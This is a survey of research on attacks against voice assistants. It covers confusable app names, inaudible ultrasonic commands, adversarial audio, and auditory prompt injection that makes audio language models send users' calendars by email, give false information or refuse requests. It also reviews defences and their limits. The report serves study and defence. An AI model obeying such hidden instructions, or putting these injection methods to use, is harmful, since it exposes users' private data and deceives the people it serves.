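Kumar and colleagues used a model to identify 381 pairs of apps in the Alexa store whose names Alexa might confuse. They looked closely at eight pairs and found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen a name to exploit the confusion. One customer had apparently been given the wrong app, and complained in a review that an app about a rock band gave facts about fish.

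Zhang and colleagues built a scanner to search the store for similar names and found more suspicious cases. One app's name made no sense on its own but matched the end of a common request for a popular rival. But the researchers wrote that they had "little idea" whether squatting or masquerading was happening in practice.

The later, larger search by Lentzsch and colleagues reduced the doubt somewhat. They found 85 pairs of names similar enough to count as potential squatting, but no systematic malicious abuse. In several cases the same developer owned both names, probably to catch more requests for a single service.

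This is the best evidence that squatting was rare, but the researchers considered only names that sounded almost identical, so they would have missed most names made by adding a word. They also could not inspect code on developers' servers, where an app might misuse what people told it. They acknowledge that squatting may have been rare because Amazon had already acted on the earlier research.

Zhang and colleagues had reported their findings to Amazon and Google in February 2018. Both companies acknowledged the problems, according to the first public version of the paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018). The researchers say that three months after the report, Amazon could detect the empty recordings an app might play to make users think it had closed, but still could not prevent squatting. Ding and colleagues also reported their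 results to Amazon, and note that it has since stopped publishing apps made with one of the templates they used in their tests.

### What remains of the voice-app stores

Google's store no longer exists in the form that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its third-party voice apps, called Conversational Actions, became unavailable on 13 June 2023, according to Google's *Conversational Actions sunset overview*. Google told users in *Conversational Actions are going away* that requests beginning "Talk to…" would stop working for these games, stories and lessons on speakers, displays and phones. A squatter therefore no longer has a catalogue of that kind to publish in. Both notices predate Gemini, so they don't show how Gemini chooses between outside services.

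Just before Alexa+ became available in 2025, Lowpass' *Amazon's Alexa+ plans worry some voice developers* reported that the new assistant would lack many of the original Alexa's 160,000 voice apps, but Amazon replied that it would support the vast majority of those that customers used. Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025) explains that the company had rebuilt its tools for common categories, such as music and smart-home devices, so that developers could keep their existing connections.

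Other developers had less success. *Skills on Alexa+*, a support page from Aiir, which makes Alexa apps for radio stations, reports that the company's apps do not appear to be compatible with Alexa+. Amazon still supports the original Alexa, but some developers are leaving it. The streaming company Plex switched off its Alexa app on 15 June 2026.

Alexa+ has a new store for outside services, which Amazon calls add-ons. Customers can still open an add-on by its invocation name, according to Amazon's developer glossary, and Alexa can still confuse one name with another. My Media's *Alexa+ Certified (Jan 2026)* (2026), a help page for a music app that works on Alexa+, advises users who cannot reach the app to add the word "skill" to their request, in case Alexa has confused the app's short name with another service.

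For now, a stranger would find it much harder to publish an Alexa+ add-on than an app for the original Alexa. According to *Build for Alexa+*, Amazon limits development to selected partners who work directly with its staff. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) lists Priceline, Lyft and Virgin Atlantic among them. Partners can connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use outside software, but this option was still in preview in July 2026.

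Amazon also has rules against impersonation. Its *Policy Requirements* allows developers to use only brands that they own or have documented permission to use, including in the phrases that customers speak. Its *certification guidelines* list intellectual property among the subjects of review. But the original Alexa had a rule against taking other companies' brand names, and Amazon still approved apps from developers posing as Samsung and Microsoft. The restriction to selected partners is probably the stronger protection, but it will last only as long as Amazon keeps the programme closed.

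Alexa+ can also suggest a service that the customer hasn't asked for by name. Amazon calls this Natural Discovery and promises partners "No name recognition required". When customers describe what they want and let Alexa choose, a confusable name matters less and Alexa's ranking, the part of the system that Ding and colleagues manipulated, matters more. A wrong choice could also cost customers more than before, because some add-ons will let them pay during the conversation with a card saved in their Amazon account.

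All four research groups ran their experiments before Alexa+ was available, so their results don't show whether it still selects the longest matching name. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' added-word trial on Alexa+ would test this directly.

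## Can a device obey a sound that people cannot hear?

Yes, several research teams since 2017 have made phones and smart speakers carry out commands too high-pitched for people to hear. The technique, called ultrasonic injection, first worked at distances of less than two metres. Later teams made it work across a room, through tabletops and with ordinary loudspeakers. Some phones from 2024 still obeyed such commands in tests published in 2025. Several defences work well in the laboratory, but device makers would have to build most of them in.

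### Why a microphone picks up the command

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal. In a perfect microphone, the signal would be exactly proportional to the pressure. Real microphones and their amplifiers come close to this for sounds that people can hear, but deviate much more for strong ultrasound. Engineers call this deviation nonlinearity.

To a good approximation, the microphone's output has a main part proportional to the sound pressure and a much smaller part proportional to the square of that pressure. In an example with invented numbers, a pressure of 1 gives a main part of 1 and a squared part of 0.01. A pressure of 10 gives a main part of 10 and a squared part of 1, which raises the squared part from about 1% of the output to about 9%. An attacker needs the squared part, so the sound has to be strong when it reaches the device, which makes distance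 the main obstacle.

Squaring also creates pitches that the original sound did not contain, including much lower ones. An attacker can prepare the ultrasound so that these lower pitches resemble speech. Devices have a filter to remove ultrasound, but it comes after the microphone and amplifier. By then the speech-like signal is already at normal speech pitches, so the filter lets it through. The wake word detector then treats it as speech, as would any other agent listening through the same microphone.

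### What DolphinAttack showed

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) tested this on 16 device models: six iPhones, an Apple Watch, an iPad, a MacBook, four Android devices, a Windows laptop, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. (Lead author Guoming Zhang is not the Nan Zhang who studied confusable voice apps.) The assistants included Siri, Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana, Samsung's S Voice, Huawei's HiVoice and Google Now, a forerunner of Google Assistant.

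All 14 models that the team tested with a wake word responded to it. When the agent was already awake, 15 of the 16 models, all but the iPhone 6 Plus, recognized every word of an inaudible command. The team used such commands to start a video call from an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and interfere with the car's navigation.

The distances varied enormously, as these examples show.

| Device | Greatest distance for waking the agent | Greatest distance for giving a command |
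|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 56 cm | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 12 cm | 18 cm |
| Nexus 5X | 11 cm | 6 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 2 cm | Failed |

Half of the 14 models woke only when the source was within 14 cm. Results varied widely between iPhone models, even though all of them ran Siri, and two iPhones of the same model behaved alike. The audio hardware therefore seems to matter more than the assistant. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers worked in an office and used whichever microphone on each device responded best.

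Background noise made the attack much less reliable. With simulated café noise, an Apple Watch still woke every time but obeyed a command to turn on airplane mode in 80% of attempts. With street noise, it woke in 90% of attempts and obeyed in 30%. Long commands failed more often than short ones, and phone numbers and web addresses were especially difficult because the recogniser had to transcribe every part correctly.

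### Across a room, through a table, from an ordinary loudspeaker

An attacker cannot simply turn up the volume to reach further, because loudspeakers are nonlinear too, and at high power the command becomes audible near the source. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, avoided this problem and woke an Amazon Echo in half of their attempts from 24 feet, a little over seven metres. The attack also worked from outside a house when the windows were open, but failed when the doors and windows were closed. The researchers did not know whether it would work with more power.

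Seven metres may no longer be the record, since *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) gives a range of 19.8 metres for DolphinAttack. That figure presumably comes from a later version, because the 2017 paper reports nothing beyond 1.75 metres.

Ultrasound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent it through a table to a phone on top, so the attacker no longer needed a clear line to the phone. According to Scientific American's *Ultrasonic Attack Device Hacks Phones through Solid Objects*, this worked on 17 phone models. The attacker could also have a conversation with the agent instead of giving it a single command, and one of the researchers told the magazine that they could get the agent to read out private messages.

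All of these attacks needed a special sound source near the victim. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) showed that the ordinary loudspeaker in a phone or computer can produce a suitable sound. An attacker could therefore hide the command in a video, website or app and be anywhere in the world when the victim plays it. This weakens the view in Bolton and colleagues' 2021 review that the need for equipment and proximity limits the threat from ultrasound.

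NUIT also has limits. Its sound lies close to the upper limit of human hearing, and the DolphinAttack team avoided part of that range because children can still hear it. When a phone plays the sound through its own loudspeaker, the attack has to work quickly, because phones mute or lower their loudspeakers once the agent activates. The agent's spoken reply may also alert the owner. Of the four assistants that Xia and colleagues studied, only Siri could be attacked through the device's own loudspeaker without an audible reply.

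### Tests on newer phones

In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked six phones through a table. Two of them, Samsung's Galaxy S24 and Huawei's Mate X6, were released in 2024, and the other four were older. The median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the agent and above 82.8% for getting it to carry out a command.

Ning and colleagues' tests included an iPhone 16 Pro, also from 2024, and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. They were testing a protective filter and report how many attacks failed with it fitted, but they don't report how many would have succeeded without it. A few attacks got past the filter at close range, which suggests that at least some of the nine devices were vulnerable.

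Neither study used a phone released in 2025 or 2026, such as the Galaxy S26. Any fix that Samsung or Huawei made by 2024 did not protect the models that Liu and colleagues tested, but either company may have fixed the problem since. The studies also provide no evidence about criminal use, because the researchers carried out all of the attacks themselves. Victims' reports would be unreliable evidence too, since someone who heard nothing might blame a software fault for a strange message or phone call.

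### Stopping the sound before it becomes speech

The most direct remedy is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound, which DolphinAttack recommends. For existing microphones, the paper proposes an added circuit that would recognise an ultrasonic command and subtract it from the signal. It does not test either idea.

The iPhone 6 Plus shows that a microphone can resist inaudible commands, but it may be a poor model to copy. Xia and colleagues traced its resistance to an amplifier that boosts the signal relatively little. They advise against using such microphones as a defence because they also make the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. Blocking only ultrasound, rather than reducing the microphone's overall sensitivity, should avoid this problem, but some devices use ultrasound to detect gestures or nearby people and would lose those functions. A redesign would also not protect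 devices that people already own.

Ning and colleagues designed their filter for such devices. It is a 3D-printed resin cover that fits over the microphone, with small cavities that absorb ultrasound and open channels that let speech through. The researchers reproduced DolphinAttack, NUIT and the attack by Roy and colleagues on five phones and four smart speakers. The filter blocked every attempt at the greatest distances reported for each attack, and more than 93% at half a metre. Ordinary commands from 20 volunteers and a synthetic voice all still worked. In loud noise and when volunteers walked around with the device, the filter still garbled more than 95% of the words in the injected commands.

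The filter's structure is fixed, so it cannot adjust to an attack designed to avoid it. Ning and colleagues also acknowledge that such covers can be bulky and unattractive. All three ultrasonic attacks in their tests travelled through the air, so the results don't show how well the cover would work against sound coming through a table. For that case, SciTechDaily reports that the SurfingAttack team suggested the simpler measure of putting the phone on a tablecloth, because soft woven fabric transmits the vibrations poorly.

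Liu and colleagues proposed a defence that needs no cover. The phone's loudspeaker continuously plays a very high-pitched interfering sound. Inside the microphone, this sound mixes with an injected command and garbles it, but it has little effect on normal speech. In tests at 50 cm, the defence blocked more than 98% of attempts with each of three attacks (DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and the team's own). It did not interfere with normal wake phrases, which the researchers played 100 times during the attacks.

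People would have to live with that sound all day. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) criticised an earlier defence that also emitted ultrasound constantly. It cited evidence that such exposure can cause headaches, nausea and hearing loss, and warned that it could drive away pets. Liu and colleagues say their defence needs little power because the loudspeaker is close to the microphone, which may reduce the risk. But they chose a pitch in the range that the DolphinAttack team considered audible to children. They tested whether the defence stopped attacks but did not test whether a family could tolerate it.

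### Looking for traces in the recording

Software could instead check whether a recorded command came from ultrasound. A manufacturer could add this check to existing devices with an update, if injected speech differs reliably enough from ordinary speech.

DolphinAttack made a first attempt at detecting injected commands with a simple machine-learning classifier. It used 24 recordings of "Hey Siri" in synthetic voices, half of them normal and half injected. After training on ten, the classifier correctly sorted the other 14, seven of which were injected. This shows that normal and injected recordings differ, but seven injected recordings are far too few to establish how often the method would fail. A detector that missed one attack in three would still have about a 6% chance of catching all seven.

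Roy and colleagues tested the idea much more thoroughly. Their detector uses two traces that the squared part of the microphone's output leaves alongside the fake command. The first is faint energy at pitches below the human voice, which rises and falls with the speech. The second is a lopsided signal, with larger peaks in one direction than the other. An attacker can add noise to disguise the pattern, but the noise itself then looks suspicious.

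The team recorded five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks, using Samsung phones and separate microphone chips. In the main results, the detector caught 98% of attacks (recall), and 97% of its alarms were correct (precision). It still caught nearly all attacks when the researchers played household noises or altered the attacks to hide the traces, although very loud noise caused some extra false alarms. The researchers could not prove mathematically that it would catch every attack.

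The precision figure would not hold in an ordinary home, because more than half of the test recordings were attacks. Suppose a household gives 20 genuine commands a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 73 a year. If the household also suffered one attack a year and the detector caught it, 73 of the 74 alarms would be false. The device would also have to respond to each alarm. Liu and colleagues point out that a warning may come after the agent has already acted, and that turning off the microphone stops the owner from using the device.

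Later researchers have questioned whether the traces are the same on every device. The EarArray team found that the lopsided peaks were a useful sign on a Samsung phone but not on two iPhone models. They also cite research showing that a skilled attacker can hide all three features the detector uses. Ning and colleagues recorded one injected command 30 times on several devices and found that one feature varied by 81% between devices. As a result, the detector misclassified the attack as a genuine command on the iPhone 14 Pro, Xiaomi 14 and Pixel 8 Pro.

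Both teams were promoting rival defences. Ning and colleagues also combined averages of the three features into a single score, which may be cruder than the original detector. Even so, their results give good reason to doubt that one set of thresholds would work on every phone. A manufacturer could adjust the detector for each phone model, but would then have to test each one separately.

Xia and colleagues designed another software detector, specifically for NUIT. It made no errors in simulation, but the team could not test it on the commercial devices they had because they could not install it on them.

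### Comparing several microphones

EarArray depends on how sound travels around the device, so it is less sensitive to differences between microphone models. Speech bends easily around a small object and reaches all sides at similar strength. Ultrasound fades faster and bends less, so it is strong on the side facing the source and weak on the far side. The speech-like trace keeps this uneven pattern, so a command that is much louder in one microphone than in another probably arrived as ultrasound. The loudest microphone shows roughly where it came from.

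The researchers built two prototypes, a cylinder the size of a smart speaker with five microphones and a phone-sized box with three. They collected 500 recordings of five commands from 25 volunteers, then played each recording as normal sound and as ultrasound, from different angles and up to three metres away. Overall accuracy was about 99%. The speaker prototype also identified the attacker's direction to within a quarter-circle in at least 97.89% of cases. Accuracy on the phone prototype was slightly lower, at above 96.8%. Nearby walls and obstacles made little difference.

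EarArray's clearest weakness appeared when the researchers used two ultrasound sources at once, which made the sound more even around the device. In the worst case, overall accuracy fell to 91.1% and EarArray caught only 85.7% of the attacks. Roy and colleagues had tried a similar comparison three years earlier and rejected it, partly for this reason and partly because they wanted a defence that would work on devices with only one or two microphones. EarArray could still be worthwhile on devices with enough microphones, since two coordinated sources make an attack harder to arrange, but its 99% accuracy does not apply to an attacker who knows how it works.

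It is also unclear how well the result would apply to real products. On the smart speakers that the EarArray team surveyed, including the Amazon Echo, all the microphones sat on the top surface. The prototype had four of its five microphones around the side, where the difference in loudness should be easier to measure. The team could not try the method on commercial devices because manufacturers do not give outsiders access to each microphone's separate signal. Amazon or Apple could run the test on its own products without adding any hardware.

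## Can altered speech or music carry a command that listeners miss?

Yes, researchers have been hiding working voice commands in noise, speech and songs for about a decade. Listeners often hear something odd but can't make out the command. Recent attacks on audio language models succeed at high rates, though mostly when researchers feed a sound file directly to the model. An alteration made for one model often fails on another, which limits what a single recording can do to a device with several agents.

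### What counts as a small change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a recording that is small by some measure of audibility but alters a machine's output. Suppose a model F turns a recording x into an output F(x), such as a transcript. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a chosen limit, that makes F(x + δ) differ from F(x). An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular output, such as the words of a command.

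Many papers measure size by the largest change to any single point in the recording. This matches human hearing poorly, as Xie, Cullen and colleagues point out in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), because people respond to the energy of a sound. A single click and a steady hiss can have the same largest change, but the hiss has far more energy. Xie and colleagues therefore use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the change:

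ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀ (energy of the speech ÷ energy of the change)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the energy of the change made to it. This ratio is only a rough guide to what people notice, because loud speech can mask one added sound and leave another of equal energy clearly audible, so a test with listeners is still necessary.

People and models can get different words from the same recording because they use different parts of it. A conventional recogniser reduces each short slice of sound to a few numbers and discards the rest, including details that help people understand speech. Patterns that people barely hear can strongly affect a trained model's output. Such patterns hardly ever occur in its training recordings, so it has probably never learned to ignore them. Someone talking to a phone may also pay no attention to a voice in the background,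 while the model processes both voices.

### From garbled speech to songs

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) garbled spoken commands and played them through loudspeakers to two phones running Google's recogniser, without knowing anything about its internal workings. They also paid people online to transcribe what they heard.

| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, garbled speech | People, normal speech | People, garbled speech |
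|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

*Percentage of attempts in which the phones or people understood the command.*

The phones recognised the garbled wake phrase as reliably as the normal one, but most people could not understand it. Nearly everyone did understand the garbled "Call 911", perhaps because Americans know the phrase well. The participants could replay each clip and earned a bonus for correct answers, so a phone's owner who heard a command only once would probably understand less. The attack stopped working beyond about 3.5 metres.

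The team then attacked an open-source recogniser whose workings they knew fully. These commands sounded more like white noise, and Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) reports that no participant could work out even half of the words. Neither kind of command is strictly an adversarial perturbation, because the researchers did not slightly alter a harmless recording, and an owner would hear a strange noise.

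Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed that small changes to recorded speech could make DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser, transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice. The attack required full knowledge of the model. It worked only when the audio file was fed directly to the recogniser, and failed when the recording was played aloud.

CommanderSong, also from 2018, hid commands in songs and again required full knowledge of an open-source recogniser, Kaldi. Later papers differ on whether it worked over the air. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists it as a file-only attack, but *Devil's Whisper* (2020), by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, says it worked over the air. Several of them also worked on CommanderSong, so their account is probably right.

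Music can also make an agent unavailable. In *Adversarial Music* (2019), Li, Qu and colleagues played music that stopped Alexa from detecting its wake word, though this attack can't issue a command. They had no access to Amazon's detector, so they designed the music using an imitation of it.

By then researchers were also trying to make hidden commands that didn't depend on one model or particular equipment. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) report doing so in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*. Devil's Whisper then extended adversarial perturbations to commercial products. The team played altered audio to Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana. They didn't know the products' models, but they could study how the same companies' public transcription services responded. For 98% of the commands they tried, they produced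 at least one clip that worked.

For the 98% figure, the team counted a clip as successful if the device obeyed it at least twice in up to 30 plays, so some clips may have failed more than nine times out of ten. That may not matter to an attacker who can keep replaying a clip, but it would matter to one who gets a single chance. None of the listeners in the team's online study could identify a command after hearing a clip once.

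*PhantomSound* (2023) reported attacks through the air on five popular commercial voice devices, again without knowledge of their models. Preparing a targeted attack took about 25 minutes.

### From recognisers to audio language models

An audio language model can receive both a user's request and a recording the user wants help with as sound. An attacker can hide an instruction in the recording so that the model acts as if the instruction came from the user. This is called auditory prompt injection. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas many other papers study how users can get a model to break its own safety rules.

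Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested Qwen2-Audio, an open model whose workings they knew fully. When they gave the model their noise as a file, it wrote "Hey Qwen", with or without a harmful command after it, in every test. They then played noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise not prepared for playback never worked, but the best-prepared version produced the target text in all ten runs.

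Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out safeguards, such as a password for sending money, and wake-word detection, so their results do not show that the noise would wake a phone. They also did not test whether people would notice the noise.

### Recordings that work whatever the user asks

An attacker may be able to alter a recorded meeting that someone asks an assistant to summarise, or a song they ask it to identify, but can't know how the user will phrase the request. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, call an attack "context-agnostic" if the same recording works regardless of what the user says or types. Their attack is called AudioHijack.

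The AudioHijack team tested 13 open models, including Qwen2-Audio, Google's Gemma 3n and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. They had full knowledge of each model and tested every altered recording on 100 requests not used to make it. The attacks made models refuse requests, claim they could not hear the audio, give false information or pass on malicious links, among other things. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control, with success rates of 15% to 42%.

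On one model, alterations built around a single request worked on only 18% to 65% of other requests, while context-agnostic alterations worked on more than 77%. A simple attack that altered 15 seconds of audio succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute recording, but only 58% of the time in a ten-minute recording.

Three of the models could use tools such as web search and email. In the most serious test, the altered audio was meant to make a model read the user's calendar and email its contents to someone else. The attack succeeded in 95% of attempts on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. The rate was lower on Voxtral Mini mainly because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

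The team also attacked three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The attack triggered unauthorised tool use in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's agent and in 65% and 41% of attempts on Mistral's. These rates probably overstate the attack's success, because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on a local model. They also sent the files directly to the companies' services, without using a loudspeaker or microphone.

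The evidence that people would miss the changes is weaker. The researchers took acoustic measurements instead of testing listeners. On average, the audio had more than 700 times the energy of the change, which suggests a subtle effect. But the alteration resembles room echo, and the researchers compared each altered recording with a copy of the original that also had echo. The measurement therefore leaves out the added echo, which a listener who knew the original might notice.

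### Commands spoken over the user

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied an attacker who plays a disguised command while the user is talking to an agent. (This is a different Liu from the lead author of *SUAD*.) Most of their commands were either distorted speech or ordinary speech that the user might not follow, for example because it was in a foreign language. These are not adversarial perturbations in the strict sense.

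The attacker needed no knowledge of the model. The team tested 11 models in a simulated environment that recorded the action each model chose without carrying it out. The attacks succeeded in 69.1% of tests on a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, 49.6% on an audio version of GPT-4o and 27% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Two of the ten types of attack used ultrasound or other very high frequencies. Without those two, the average success rate on Gemini 3 Pro is about 64%.

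Flash-Lite's low figure does not mean it was more secure, because it carried out only 42% of the user's requests even when nobody was attacking it, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that understands speech better also understands an attacker's speech better.

During the attacks, Gemini 3 Pro completed the user's own request 41% of the time. A user who asked for the weather and got no forecast might suspect a problem, but many would probably assume the agent had misheard them.

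Some of the attacks also worked through the air. In a small test with foreign-language commands played from two to five metres away, 10 of 12 attempts succeeded. Liu and colleagues then tested what 20 volunteers aged 20 to 40 noticed, using a Doubao AI phone. The volunteers did not know when an attack would occur or what it would sound like. They often noticed the distorted commands. When a command was in a dialect or another language, they sometimes noticed a voice but did not understand the command.

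So a listener can notice a sound and still miss the command. This may be enough for an attacker in a café, where nobody investigates every nearby voice, but an unexplained voice in a quiet bedroom would be much more alarming. All the volunteers came from the researchers' own laboratory, and the group was too small to show how often the wider public would notice.

### Predicting what the user will say next

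An attacker's best sound for disrupting live speech depends on words the user has not yet spoken. Xie and colleagues' system transcribed the start of a sentence, used a language model to predict how it would continue, and generated a sound to garble the next three seconds.

This attack was untargeted, so it could spoil a transcript but not insert a chosen command. At best, it raised the recogniser's word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%. The same design without text predictions reached 15.2%.

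The best result assumed that the attack sound was ready immediately, but the system took about 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. At realistic speeds, the language model's predictions helped only a little. With a half-second delay, the error rate averaged about 19% with predictions and 17% without them. With a one-second delay, the averages were 17% and 14%.

It is also unclear why the predictions helped. Replacing them with the recogniser's transcript of the words that actually came next usually weakened the attack. All the tests used recorded files, so room noise and playback might reduce the effect further.

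Knowledge of language can also protect the system under attack. Xie and colleagues' attack had almost no effect on Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser. They suggest that its resistance comes partly from its ability to infer damaged words from the words around them, along with its training and the way it represents sound. The same ability to fill gaps can also cause errors, as Apple found when recognisers "hallucinated" its wake phrase.

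### Does an attack on one model work on another?

Agents from different companies usually run different models. If alterations made for one model also worked on others, one recording could command several agents. The results so far suggest that this is difficult to achieve.

| Attack | Made for | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | Kaldi | A slightly modified version | Failed |
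| AudioHijack | Local Voxtral Mini | Mistral's hosted Voxtral Mini | 52–97% success |
| AudioHijack | Local Voxtral Mini | Mistral's hosted Voxtral Small | 14–65% success |
| Xie and colleagues' attack | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT, a similar recogniser | 9–19% of words wrong with no delay, against about 2% normally |
| Xie and colleagues' attack | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT | Whisper | Almost no effect |

The CommanderSong result comes from *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). The two Voxtral models process sound with the same component but use different language models, which may explain why the attack partly transferred. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) found a similar pattern in systems that identify speakers, where attacks became harder to transfer as the two systems became less alike.

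*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reports that audio attacks can transfer from one speech recognition system to another, contradicting an earlier study. The Devil's Whisper team also achieved transfer. Attacks made using a basic imitation of one Google transcription service transferred only 25% of the time, and the team had to improve the method to get its final results. The final clips also worked on Siri, although Apple offered no public transcription service for the team to study.

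An altered sound usually has to fool both the wake-word detector and the main model to wake a sleeping agent and command it. Devil's Whisper shows that this is possible, since its clips included wake words. But the AudioHijack recordings and Liu and colleagues' overlapping commands did not have to wake the agent because the user was already using it.

Poor transfer also does not protect against speech that any capable model can understand. Liu and colleagues' foreign-language commands succeeded in at least 46% of tests on each of the 11 models. On a phone with several agents, this kind of attack may be more worrying than a finely tuned alteration, because the attacker does not need to know which agent is active.

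### Compression and filtering

Compressing audio removes details that people are unlikely to miss, and may also remove an adversarial perturbation. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, compression with EnCodec, which uses a neural network, stopped every attack that had travelled through the air. Changing the recording's sample rate also worked, as did full-strength noise reduction, but weaker noise reduction did not help. The researchers warned that an attacker who knew about these defences could probably design around them, but did not test this.

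In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) designed audio alterations to survive compression and tested them with several common formats. They tried the attacks on three models, in scenarios that included a banking agent and a job-interview screener. After compression with Opus, a format used for internet calls and voice messages, the attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average at moderate quality settings. In a direct comparison on one model, a conventional attack also trained to withstand Opus never succeeded more than 26% of the time.

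The new alterations also survived MP3 compression. AAC compression blocked nearly all the attacks in the banking scenario on two of the models, but between 54% and 66% still succeeded on the third. A company therefore can't rely on compression as its only defence.

Roh and colleagues did not play their altered speech through the air, and an alteration made for one of their models did not work on the other two. Their changes were much stronger than AudioHijack's. In the direct comparison, the original speech had about four times as much energy as the change. The words remained intelligible, but a listener might well notice that the recording sounded wrong.

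### Telling the model what to ignore

Another approach is to tell the model to follow the user's instructions and treat everything else it hears as data. This is difficult when both arrive as sound. Sadasivan and colleagues instructed Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise, but their targeted attack still worked every time. The AudioHijack team gave a model examples of attacks and correct responses, but this reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour.

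Liu and colleagues tested two sets of defensive instructions on one model, and the instructions helped only somewhat. They argue that such instructions come too late because the model has already processed the mixed sounds together.

In the AudioHijack tests, asking a model to check its own answer caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases. The check was better at spotting obviously malicious responses than simple refusals, which can look like normal behaviour.

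### Detectors and informed attackers

Carlini and colleagues' 2016 paper reported a classifier that detected its own hidden commands with 99.8% accuracy. Later attacks have been harder to detect. The AudioHijack paper adapted an existing detector that distorts a recording slightly and checks how much the model's output changes. With all four types of distortion, the detector did only a little better than guessing. PhantomSound succeeded more than 95% of the time against three systems meant to tell a live voice from a loudspeaker.

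A more promising detector examines the model's internal calculations. AudioHijack works partly by making a model give more weight to the altered recording than to the user's request, and the researchers trained a detector to recognise this shift. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When they modified the attack to evade the detector, it caught only 69%, and 90% of its alarms were correct, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. The detector still made the attack harder for someone who knew about it. Only someone with access to the model's internal calculations can use the detector, which for most commercial agents means the company that runs the model.

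Liu and colleagues tested software that splits overlapping sounds before they reach the agent. It checks whether the sounds come from different speakers and blocks the audio if the second voice seems to contain a meaningful instruction. The software reduced the average success rate of foreign-language attacks from 72% to 29%, and of dialect attacks from 56% to 19%.

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on where people use the agent. The software wrongly blocked 1 of 200 harmless requests with street noise, 28 of 200 with cafeteria noise and 70 of 200 with recordings from a meeting. A family talking around a kitchen table might cause similar problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could replay or clone the user's voice, which would make the speakers harder to tell apart. They did not test the defence against such an attacker.

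Poor transfer could help with detection. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* proposes running two different recognisers and flagging the audio if their transcripts differ. This should work best against alterations tuned to one model. It would probably miss a clearly spoken foreign command, because both recognisers could transcribe it correctly.

Developers could also use adversarial training, which teaches models to resist altered recordings by training them on examples. Roh and colleagues suggest this for attacks that survive compression, but leave testing to future work. Until then, asking the user to confirm a risky action may be more dependable, because it can work even when the model has misunderstood the sound. Voxtral Mini's requests for confirmation offer some support for this, but attacks on it still succeeded in 59% of attempts,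 partly because the model itself decided when to ask.

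## How often do agents respond to speech that was not meant for them?

In a large 2020 test using television shows, news and recorded speech, smart speakers activated by mistake once every 1.5 to 35 hours, depending on the wake word. A second check in the cloud rejected about half of these activations for most wake words. People can also activate devices on purpose through a broadcast, as Burger King did in 2017, and researchers have made an Amazon Echo carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker.

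### Thirteen days of television and recorded speech

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. Seven listened for English wake words: four Echo Dots, each set to a different word, and one speaker each for Google Assistant, Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. The others were three Chinese smart speakers and a German one.

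The team placed the smart speakers in a soundproof room, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and fitted a light sensor over each smart speaker's activity light. They played 13 sets of English audio, each lasting 24 hours. Five sets came from television shows, four from American news programmes and four from speech collections used to develop speech recognisers. They played each set twice and replayed the audio behind each suspected activation ten times to confirm it. Two reviewers then removed cases where somebody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

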